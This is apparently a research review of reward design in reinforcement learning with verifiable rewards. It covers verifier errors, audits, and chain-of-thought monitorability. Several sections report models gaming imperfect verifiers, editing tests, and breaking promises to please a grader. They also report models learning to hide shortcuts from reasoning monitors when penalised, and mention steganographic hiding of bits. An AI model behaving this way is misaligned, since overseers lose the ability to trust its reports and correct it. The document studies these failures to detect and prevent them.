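Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training on an imperfect verifier lowers correctness. Let p_G be the probability that the policy gives a correct answer and p_H the probability that it gives an accepted error. The pass rate is p = p_G + p_H, and the share of passing answers that are wrong is q = p_H / p. The reward depends only on p. Since p_G = p(1 − q), a small change in the policy changes correctness by

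Δp_G = (1 − q) · Δp − p · Δq

The first part is what correctness gains from a higher pass rate. The second is what it loses when the passing answers shift towards errors. Reward rises while correctness falls when Δp is positive and

p · Δq > (1 − q) · Δp

Suppose 60% of answers pass and 30% of those are wrong, so 42% of all answers are correct. If the pass rate rises to 70% and the share of passing answers that are wrong rises to 35%, correctness rises to 45.5%. If that share rises to 45% instead, correctness falls to 38.5%, but the reward looks the same in both cases.

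Whether q grows depends on how the groups of answers are connected inside the model. For each group there is a direction in which changing the parameters raises the group's log-probability fastest. Call these directions s_G for correct answers, s_H for accepted errors and s_N for rejected answers. In the simplified training that Moya and colleagues analyse, q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

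The first part is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. A lesson like "end with the right digits" could have this effect if copying is an easier way to follow it than calculating. The second part is never negative. It arises because accepted errors make up a share q of the rewarded examples, so for given directions they reinforce themselves more as they become more common.

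In the simplest case, a prompt has one answer of each kind and each answer has its own parameter. The condition then reduces to p_H > p_G, so the more common passing answer extends its lead. Starting conditions also mattered in Moya and colleagues' larger simulations. Correctness rose throughout when 10% of passing answers were wrong at the start, fell throughout at 50%, and rose at first and then fell at 30%. Early progress therefore does not prove that a verifier is safe.

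### Why the training log cannot reveal accepted errors

Training logs alone are not enough to determine whether the answers that pass the verifier are right. Two tasks can have the same prompts, verifier and starting policy, even if every passing answer is right in the first task and some are wrong in the second. If both training runs also use the same random numbers, the policy writes the same answers, the verifier returns the same scores, and the updates are identical. The logs therefore match, including every probability and gradient. An alarm computed from them goes off in both runs or in neither, so it either raises a false alarm in the first run or misses the wrong answers in the second.

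Moya and colleagues prove two further limits with the same kind of argument. Even if a developer knows that some passing answers are wrong, no method that uses only the log can be guaranteed to identify them. No automatic correction based on the log can be guaranteed to accept fewer wrong answers without also rejecting correct ones, because the log also fits another possible task in which the correct and wrong answers are swapped. A penalty for drifting from the original model is subject to the same limit, since it contains no information about correctness.

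These limits apply to guarantees, and a developer who knows something about the task can still rule out many of the possibilities. For example, anyone who knows that the fifth Fibonacci number is 5 can see that a function returning 0 is wrong, regardless of the three tests' results. A sudden drop in answer length is also suspicious, but only because people know roughly how long a real answer should be.

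### How audits help

An audit determines whether a passing answer is correct, for instance by having a person or a slower, more thorough program check it. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct each update in four steps.

1. Audit a random share of the passing answers. If the share is one in four, count each error found as four.
2. From these errors, estimate the direction that would raise p_H fastest.
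3. Remove from that direction whatever would change the pass rate.
4. Along with the usual update, move the parameters the opposite way.

To a first approximation, the correction doesn't change p, so whatever it subtracts from p_H it adds to p_G. However, p_H falls overall only if the correction is stronger than the verifier's own push towards errors.

The proof assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, that the verifier and the prompts stay fixed, and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. It also assumes that audits are accurate and cover every accepted error the policy can produce. Auditing a random sample meets the coverage condition only on average, and small samples give noisy corrections. If the verifier rejects some correct answers, accepted errors and total correctness can both fall.

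The language-model experiment relaxes some of these assumptions. Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, had to use a table to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits. The verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for the last pair, so copying the hint earned full reward. Moya and colleagues first trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 rollouts each, and repeated this with five random seeds.

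| Training | Passed the verifier | Correct | Accepted errors | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% | – |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% | 0 |
| GRPO, every passing answer audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% | 293 |
| GRPO, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% | 72 |

The third step made less difference than the theory might suggest. Without it, correctness reached 98.4% with full auditing, but more slowly. After five rounds, the version without this step scored 65.6% on a separate set of prompts, compared with 85.0% for the full method.

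This was an easy test for audits because the model had learned the exploit in advance, so accepted errors were common from the start and nearly all of the same kind. A small number of audits can miss rarer errors. If 1% of passing answers are wrong, 72 random audits have a 48% chance of finding none, and finding at least one with 95% probability takes about 300.

### Does the habit spread beyond the task?

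A policy that learns to exploit one verifier might do so only on that task, or it might learn something more general, such as working out what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) as evidence of wider effects. In that study, training on overt reward hacking made the model misbehave more on prompts unlike those it had trained on. Inoculation prompting, which presents the exploit as acceptable during training, reduced this effect but can still leave some unwanted behaviour. The cheating in that study was overt, whereas *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* notes that its own wrong programs read like honest attempts, so its model may not have learned anything about cheating.

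Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured the general habit more directly. A model that serves the grader behaves the same as one that serves its developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of made-up documents in which the two conflict. One set describes a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a company leadership that values honesty. The other set reverses the two. If the copies then behave differently, the model's beliefs about the grader are influencing its behavior. Stating in the prompt what the grader rewards works less well, because models often recognize this as a test.

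They applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model can finish a task only by breaking an explicit promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
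| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the first set changed little. The second set made it far more honest. In 14 coding tests about harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, the influence of the grader's supposed preference also grew during training on average. The relative influence of other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little, which suggests that the later versions had not just become more responsive to all documents. Separately, training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to exploit its rewards raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

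The o3 results call for caution because they come from a single training run and the increase varied from test to test. None of these versions had received the safety training that a released model gets. The documents also made honesty more prominent in general, which may be why both sets lowered the early version's rate. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a first attempt to repeat the finding elsewhere, applied the method to versions of OLMo 3 from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. It was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that RLVR does not always produce the habit.

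*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical account of why some traits spread during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, provided training is varied enough.

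As a simplified example, suppose a habit becomes ten times as common with every 1,000 updates in which it earns reward. One habit exploits a single environment. Another, working out what the grader rewards, earns reward in every environment but starts out 1,000 times rarer. After 6,000 updates in that single environment, both habits have grown a millionfold, so the general one is still 1,000 times rarer. If the 6,000 updates are instead spread evenly over six environments, including that one, the specific habit grows only tenfold while the general one still grows a millionfold, which makes the general habit 100 times as common as the specific one.

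The calculation omits the strategy of honestly trying to do the task, which also earns reward in every environment where the verifier is accurate. The argument about variety gives no reason to expect training to favour pleasing the grader over doing the task. The two strategies earn different rewards only where the verifier makes mistakes, so variety may be much less dangerous with accurate verifiers than with error-prone ones. Van der Weij and colleagues have tested their framework on several training set-ups, but the o3 results don't isolate variety as the cause of the increase seen in that run.

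### What to watch during a run

The first signal to check is the log of separate reward terms, which is already part of the procedure for setting weights. In a run like Verma's, a developer would look for word overlap levelling off or falling while grounding rises and the search penalty shrinks. The other signals have to come from outside the reward to catch errors that the reward accepts.

Held-out accuracy is the most important of these, provided that a different checker computes it. In Moya and colleagues' experiment, 99.4% of answers to new prompts passed the verifier, but only 2.2% were correct. Testing on new problems with the same verifier would have missed this failure. The second checker runs only occasionally, so it can be too slow to use in training. It could use a fuller set of tests, a puzzle with the names changed, or a judge given only the request.

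The evaluation must also be large enough to detect a change in score. For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points with 36 questions, 4.4 points with 500 and 3.1 points with 1,000. A fall like the one from 26.8% to 19.9% can't be distinguished from noise in a single set of 36 questions but is fairly clear with 500.

Counts of behaviour often show what has changed before anyone knows whether it is harmful. Verma logs each rollout's searches, retrieved documents, grounding and repeated queries, whether the agent tried a new query after a failed one, and the type of failure. The log separates problems that one accuracy figure hides. On one dataset the agent mostly found the right passage and copied the wrong words from it, while on another it never found the passage. In other tasks the useful counts are different:

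- the average length, and the share of outputs that hit the limit
- the share of answers that are empty or identical across prompts
- the share of two-word sequences that are unique, which fell from 0.71 to 0.18 when Yoon and colleagues' model began to repeat itself
- attempts to open or change test files
- names of particular objects in answers that should state a general rule

A count only matches patterns that someone has thought of, so people also need to read rollouts. A random sample of passing answers gives an unbiased estimate of q. If all 60 answers in a sample are right, the true share of errors is probably below 5%. People can find exploits faster by reading the answers with the highest rewards and the answers to prompts that the policy has only recently started to pass, where Yoon and colleagues found the largest drop in quality. The model's written reasoning can also help, unless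 training has taught the model to hide what it is doing.

Developers can also decide before training which tasks to check most closely. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran both the weak and the fuller tests on them. The tasks where the two sets of tests disagreed most were largely those where training later rewarded the most errors (rank correlation 0.80). Developers still need to check a random sample from every task, because testing the untrained model can't find an exploit that the policy hasn't learned yet.

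These checks have to continue throughout the run. Helff and colleagues' two scores agreed until about step 250, so a check at step 200 would have found nothing. When a check fails, the developer should go back to a version saved before the scores separated, fix the faulty reward term and continue training from there. The latest version may have the highest reward and still be worse than an earlier one, as Verma's agent was at step 1,000.

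## What reward terms do to the model's written reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers read it to learn how the model reached its answer. It often states a plan outright, such as editing a test so that broken code will pass. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the chain of thought can catch far more misbehaviour than watching actions and outputs alone. OpenAI also relies on being able to monitor its models when it argues that they are safe, according to its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026).

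Some reward terms act on this text. A term that makes outputs shorter or tidier can also make cheating harder to see.

### Which terms score the reasoning

A designer can test each reward term by changing the reasoning while keeping the final answer fixed. If the term's value changes, the term scores the reasoning directly.

| Term | What the program reads in the reasoning | How the policy can score higher with the same answer |
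|---|---|---|
| Correctness or box overlap | Nothing | It can't |
| Length charge | The number of tokens | Leave out steps or abbreviate |
| Required tags | The tags | Move text inside or outside them |
| Language rule | The share of words in one language | Replace foreign words |
| Penalty for stated intentions | Phrases or meaning | Reword the intention or leave it out |

Bin Tarek and Beheshti's penalty for reasoning that resembles "the correct answer is" belongs in the last row.

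A correctness reward depends only on the final answer, but it still changes the reasoning, because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Two rollouts with the same answer get the same reward, so reasoning that mentions a shortcut is rewarded as much as reasoning that hides it.

Even when the reward is neutral toward the written reasoning, that reasoning can be incomplete. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) gave models hints that pointed to wrong answers and rewarded them for choosing those answers. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings their written reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

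### Penalizing what the model admits

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

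For example, suppose 200 of every 1,000 solutions took a shortcut at the start, and the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%.

| Per 1,000 solutions | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 200 | 252 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 178 | 160 |
| Not mentioned | 22 | 92 |

In this example, cheating rose by a quarter, and cheating that the reasoning didn't mention quadrupled. A developer who counted suspicious words in the reasoning would think that cheating had fallen by more than half. Among solutions whose reasoning mentioned no shortcut, the share that contained one rose from about 3% to 11%.

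In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This suggests that the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, although the evidence is only one pair of small runs.

The table shows how such a penalty can work in GRPO. It gives the advantages for two groups of four rollouts, assuming that passing the checker adds 1 to the reward and mentioning a shortcut subtracts 0.5.

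| Problem | Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Honest, passes | 1 | +0.90 |
| | Honest, fails | 0 | −1.51 |
| | Shortcut, mentioned | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| | Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | +0.90 |
| Harder | Two honest attempts, both fail | 0 | −0.90 each |
| | Shortcut, mentioned | 0.5 | +0.30 |
| | Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | +1.51 |

On the easier problem, the update favours the silent shortcut and the honest solution equally. On the harder one, it favours the silent shortcut most, the open shortcut next and the honest solution least. A larger penalty would discourage the open shortcut on both problems but not the silent one, because the checker still accepts it.

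Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found the same pattern in March 2025. They trained a model on programming tasks and had a second model read its reasoning for signs of cheating. When they penalized the reasoning that the second model flagged, the first model cheated less at first. With enough training, it went on cheating but stopped stating its intention, so the second model could no longer detect the cheating.

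Other companies have made the same kind of mistake as Google, with less obvious effects. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function, and that similar errors affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI discovered that it had graded the reasoning in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. An outside reviewer concluded in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident had raised.

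The amount and kind of pressure probably matter. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, which a person reading the reasoning would also look for. A grader that sees the reasoning but judges something else, such as politeness, gives the model less incentive to hide a shortcut.

The designer can easily test for these accidents before training. They write two rollouts with the same answer, one with an admission of a shortcut in its reasoning and one without, and score both with every term. Any term meant to ignore the reasoning should give both the same score. If a language model acts as the judge, the code can remove the reasoning before passing it the output.

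### Rules about language

R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward term equal to the share of words in the intended language. If the prompt is in English and 850 of the 1,000 words in the reasoning are English, the term is 0.85.

DeepSeek tested the language-consistency term on a 7-billion-parameter model. The term kept the language of the reasoning consistent, whereas without it the model mixed languages more as training went on. Accuracy with the term was about the same on mathematics and slightly lower on programming. DeepSeek accepted the lower accuracy because people prefer reasoning they can read.

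*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) offers a theory of why reasoning drifts towards strange or apparently meaningless language. Supervised training penalizes departures from its examples, but a verifier that checks only the answer gives the same reward for any reasoning that leads to the same answer. The paper proves that RLVR therefore allows unlimited drift, while supervised training does not. In its experiments, drift appeared when RLVR taught a kind of reasoning that the base model could not already produce.

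The paper also proves that limiting drift limits the expected reward. This makes sense because a rule about wording removes some of the texts the policy could have used to reach the answer. The result suggests that keeping reasoning readable lowers the performance of the most capable models, though the loss may be small, as it was in DeepSeek's test.

Counting words also doesn't measure whether they make sense. OpenAI's o3 has written phrases such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" in its reasoning. DeepSeek's term would give this phrase the maximum score because all three words are English. Where developers still use a KL penalty, it can discourage such wording too.

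### Pressure to be brief

A length penalty applies to every token, including those in which the model admits to taking a shortcut. Suppose that every rollout in a group is correct, that the reward is correctness minus a fixed penalty per token, and that the standard deviation of the lengths is 500 tokens. Leaving out a 60-token explanation of a shortcut then raises a rollout's advantage by about 60/500 = 0.12, whatever the size of the penalty, as in the earlier examples. The policy would gain just as much by leaving out 60 tokens of needless checking, so what it drops first depends on what it can omit without getting the answer wrong, which often includes the explanation of a shortcut.

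Some evidence suggests that shorter reasoning is less useful to a reader. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a model that became harder to monitor after training compressed its reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) compares models and settings and finds that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. This comparison is weaker evidence about length penalties, because giving a model more room to think is different from training it to be brief.

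Other results favor shorter reasoning. When Anthropic gave models hints and checked whether they mentioned using them, the reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity was not the main reason for the omissions. An experiment by He and colleagues that rewarded longer outputs also produced increasingly repetitive text, which takes longer to read without adding information. In theory, longer text also has more room for hidden messages. A model that hides one bit in every 100 words can hide 50 bits in 5,000 words but only 5 in 500.

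These results are compatible because removing repetition can make reasoning easier to read, while further compression can remove steps the reader needs. Anthropic's comparison doesn't test a length penalty, since the same models wrote both the longer and the shorter texts. The compression result is the most direct evidence, and it supports caution about strong pressure to shorten reasoning more than avoiding all length terms.

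If a developer mainly wants to prevent runaway outputs, a soft penalty near the length limit puts less pressure on the model to shorten ordinary explanations than a penalty on every token does.

### Whether to score the reasoning at all

The strictest policy is never to score the reasoning. A model then gains nothing by disguising it. Google cites the Argon run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning, and OpenAI also aims to avoid grading chains of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends more broadly that developers of the most capable models consider how their decisions affect written reasoning, because its usefulness may be fragile.

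Taken literally, this policy also rules out length penalties and language terms. Outputs are then longer, and the reasoning may become unreadable. A developer who finds a plan to cheat in the reasoning can't penalize it and has to improve the checker instead, which is more work but removes the reward for cheating.

A less strict policy is to score only the length or language of the reasoning, not its content. These terms can save money or keep the text readable, and a token count doesn't depend on whether the model's plan is honest. The drawbacks are the small loss of accuracy in DeepSeek's test and the risk that the model omits useful explanations to save tokens. This seems a reasonable compromise for most composite rewards, provided that the length pressure is mild and the developer checks what the model leaves out.

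Developers can also deliberately score the content of the reasoning and check the result by other means. Bakker and Anwar, without using labels or a monitor, reward the mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output, which is the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. Suppose half of a model's answers are unsafe. Reasoning that is always the same carries 0 bits of information about which answers are unsafe, while reasoning that always reveals whether the answer will be unsafe carries 1 bit.

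This extra training made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning had been damaged by earlier training: one through compression, one through training against a monitor, and one through training on made-up documents. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from undamaged models. A reward on reasoning can therefore improve it, and Google's experience doesn't mean that every such reward is harmful.

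Informative reasoning may still be unreadable. A model could write "blue" before every unsafe answer and "green" before every safe one, which carries the full bit of information but means nothing to a reader who doesn't know the code. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues) shows that mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring. A developer who rewards mutual information needs a separate test of whether a monitor understands the text.

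The case for leaving reasoning alone also depends on how long it stays useful for monitoring. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to shape their reasoning on request, which makes it harder for them to hide things there. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better at shaping its reasoning, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase this control, and that models which predict text better can solve more problems without writing any reasoning. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought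 monitorability*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing moving beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

Whatever the policy, a developer can use Google's method to measure how often the reasoning leaves out a shortcut. A separate program looks for shortcuts in the solutions, and the developer counts how many of them the reasoning mentions. About 100 detected shortcuts at each checkpoint are enough to distinguish an unmentioned share of 11% from one of 36%, since the margins of error are about 6 and 9 percentage points. The program has to work without relying on the reasoning, or it will miss the unmentioned shortcuts.

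## Comparing reward designs fairly

A reward that keeps the reasoning readable may also make answers longer or less accurate, so a single score is rarely enough to tell which of two designs is better.

### The trade-off curve

One design beats another if it does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. The trade-off curve is the set of designs that no other design beats. Suppose three designs have the following accuracy and brevity scores. The last three columns give each design's weighted sum for three different accuracy weights, with the remaining weight on brevity.

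| Design | Accuracy | Brevity | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.58 | Weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

All three designs are on the curve, but B does not rank first under any weighting. A scores higher than B when the weight on accuracy is above 0.545, and C scores higher than B when it is below 0.615. Every weight meets at least one of these conditions.

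On a graph of brevity against accuracy, B lies below the straight line from A to C. At B's accuracy of 0.55, the line is at a brevity of 0.55, while B reaches only 0.50. As the weight changes, the winner switches from C to A and is never B. The same limit applies to training, so if these were the only three policies available, maximising a weighted sum would lead to A or C, whatever the weights.

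Other rules can select B, such as choosing the most accurate design with a brevity of at least 0.5, or the design with the highest product of accuracy and brevity (0.275 for B, 0.27 for C and 0.16 for A). However, a system that chose between A and C by coin flip would beat B, averaging 0.55 on both measures. Missing B therefore matters only if each answer, and not just the average, has to be reasonably accurate and reasonably short.

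Changing the weights in a mixture of reward terms can change both accuracy and response length, so a fair comparison requires training both mixtures at several weight settings and comparing their accuracy at the same length. In the video experiment described earlier, doubling one weight under GRPO raised accuracy more than switching to GDPO did. A test at equal weights alone would have missed this.

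Comparing designs on one measure can also be unfair to a design with a different goal. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-tested the two versions of Aggarwal and Welleck's L1 model on the 2024 AIME. They scored 24.4% and 27.7%, compared with 28.7% for the model they started from. Neither version improved accuracy on this test, but L1's purpose was to meet a requested length, which accuracy doesn't measure.

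### Control runs

A model trained on a new reward mixture may beat the untrained model for reasons that have little to do with the mixture's reward terms. Four controls help separate these reasons.

| Control | What it means if the control does as well |
|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | The extra terms did not improve accuracy |
| Format reward only | The gain may come mostly from readable answers |
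| Random reward | The gain does not depend on what the reward measures |
| Untrained model with a better prompt or a larger token limit | The gain was available without training |

In the format-and-length study described earlier, the format control gave one Qwen model 91% of the gain from rewarding correct answers.

The token limit matters most when the composite reward penalizes length. Suppose a model gets 60% of its finished answers right, but the limit cuts off 30% of its answers, so it scores 42%. If training only shortens the answers, so that the limit cuts off 5%, the score rises to 57% with no improvement in reasoning. Testing the untrained model with a larger limit would reveal this.

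Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most had understated the untrained model's score. The usual causes were the prompt format, the answer parser, the sampling temperature and the token limit. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when evaluated properly.

### Gains from random rewards

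*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), one of those seven papers, is the best-known case for running a random-reward control. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, with GRPO for 300 steps under several rewards.

| Reward | What earns 1 point | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
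| Incorrect answer | Matching a common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards, assigned by coin flip, produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when rewarded for incorrect answers or for format, but Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under random, incorrect-answer and format rewards. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewards not based on the answer key changed the Qwen model's score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

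Shao and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the model's existing tendency to write Python code. Before training, it did so in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to more than 90%. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points, while the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that even a meaningless prompt raised the Qwen model's score by 19.4 points over its default prompt.

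The starting score was also low. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same untrained model with well-chosen settings. Against that baseline, training with the random reward added 6.5 points and training with the correct reward added 14.2. This comparison is rough, because better settings might also have raised the trained models' scores.

### Why only some models show the effect

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025) argue that the Qwen models had already seen the MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer test, neither model completed any problem word for word. The team then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained the Qwen model on them. Correct rewards improved performance steadily, random rewards gave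 no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) links the retrieval of memorised answers to particular layers of the network. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which could include questions the model learned to solve.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that memorisation is the whole explanation. Random rewards also helped QwQ-32B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In one run, the Llama model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 before training became unstable. A weaker Qwen model that may also have seen the test did not gain as much. They conclude that stronger models benefit more. But they acknowledge signs that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 had seen MATH-500, so the Llama result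 doesn't rule out memorisation.

Their theory also doesn't explain why random rewards would improve a model. In the theory, random rewards do less damage when most answers in a group are already correct, which can explain why a strong model loses little. But a coin flip is equally likely to reward a correct or a wrong answer, so something else has to produce the gain.

The mechanism is still unsettled. Shao and colleagues propose that it is GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise only to 60%, while a token at 85% has a limit of 102%, which it can never reach. Random updates would then tend to strengthen whatever the model already does confidently. Their runs without the limit did not reliably improve. But Chen and colleagues saw gains when they removed the limit and sometimes losses when they kept it. They also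 found that the limit affected at most 0.2% of tokens in this model.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that memorised answers are not the only cause. Mao, Yu and colleagues tested OLMo-2-7B checkpoints from different points in its original training, using newly generated problems. In one experiment, they trained two checkpoints 16 times each on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint had already been trained on an extra 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected text.

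| Source of the rollouts | Version trained | Score before | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from identical data, so the quality of the rollouts can't explain the difference. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Random rewards therefore seem to bring out abilities that the model already has and the prompt triggers. These can include recalling memorised answers, which would explain why Qwen gained so much on MATH-500 and so little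 on newer tests.

The control has to use the same model as the mixture, because a random reward's lack of effect on Llama is weak evidence about its effect on Qwen. The control also needs several runs. In the second row of the table, one run reached 80.0%, but the average was 18.0%.

In a composite reward, the developer can apply this control to a single term by shuffling its scores among the rollouts in each group. This keeps the spread of the scores but removes their information about individual rollouts. If the results don't change, the policy was not learning from what that term measures.

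### Removing one term at a time

An ablation estimates a reward term's contribution by removing the term, training again, and measuring the change in results. This works if the terms act independently. The invented scores below show two ways it fails.

| Reward | Terms that overlap | Terms that need each other |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 40% | 40% |
| Correctness and X | 50% | 40% |
| Correctness and Y | 50% | 40% |
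| Correctness, X and Y | 50% | 50% |

If either of two reward components, X or Y, is enough on its own, removing just one from the full reward changes nothing, so both look useless, although removing both lowers the score by 10 points. If X and Y help only when used together, removing either one lowers the score by 10 points, so they seem to add 20 points in total when they add only 10.

Testing every combination of terms avoids this problem, but with five optional terms that means 32 designs. An alternative needs only 12: the full reward, correctness alone, the full reward with each optional term removed in turn, and correctness with each one added in turn. If a term's effect when removed differs from its effect when added, it probably interacts with another term.

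The value of a reward term depends on the model as well as on the other terms. Shao and colleagues found that a format reward made OLMo2-7B-SFT worse, but the model gained 8.9 points when they gave the reward only to answers that were in the right format and contained no Python. It had been writing code in 98% of its answers, and those answers were right about half as often as its answers without code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is good at reasoning with code, and the same ban on Python eliminated its gain from the format reward.

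Under GRPO, removing one reward term also raises the effective weights of the others. In the photograph example, removing localisation raises the effective weight of correctness from 0.78 to 0.90 and that of format from 0.13 to 0.16. The ablation result therefore reflects both the missing term and the changed weights.

*Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, Pradipta's 2025 bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, found that a reward combining accuracy and format reached 48.4% on GSM8K, while mixtures with four and five terms reached 22.8% and 29.9%. However, the test covered only one 1.5-billion-parameter model and one dataset, with five runs per mixture, and the weights changed along with the terms. The format-and-length study is a stronger test of whether an extra term does harm, because it changed only the length score and found that adding it helped all six models, though neither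 reward included correctness.

### How much of a difference is noise

If a model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its score on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table gives the values at 50% accuracy. The last column is for the difference in score between two models tested on separate sets of questions.

| Questions | Standard error of one score | Standard error of a difference |
|---|---|---|
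| 30 | 9.1 points | 12.9 points |
| 36 | 8.3 points | 11.8 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 1.0 point |

Testing both models on the same questions makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose two models differ on 60 of 500 questions, with the first right on 35 of them and the second on 25. The first leads by 2 points, and the standard error of that lead is about 1.5 points instead of 3.2, but the lead is still too small to rely on.

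Verma saw a ranking based on 36 questions change when the test grew to 500. But a difference in set-up is more likely than chance to explain the gap between the search agent's two scores mentioned earlier, 30.8% and 23.1%. Even if each evaluation had used only 500 questions, the gap would be about 2.8 standard errors. When results don't reproduce, Verma advises checking the sample size, the decoding settings and the answer extractor.

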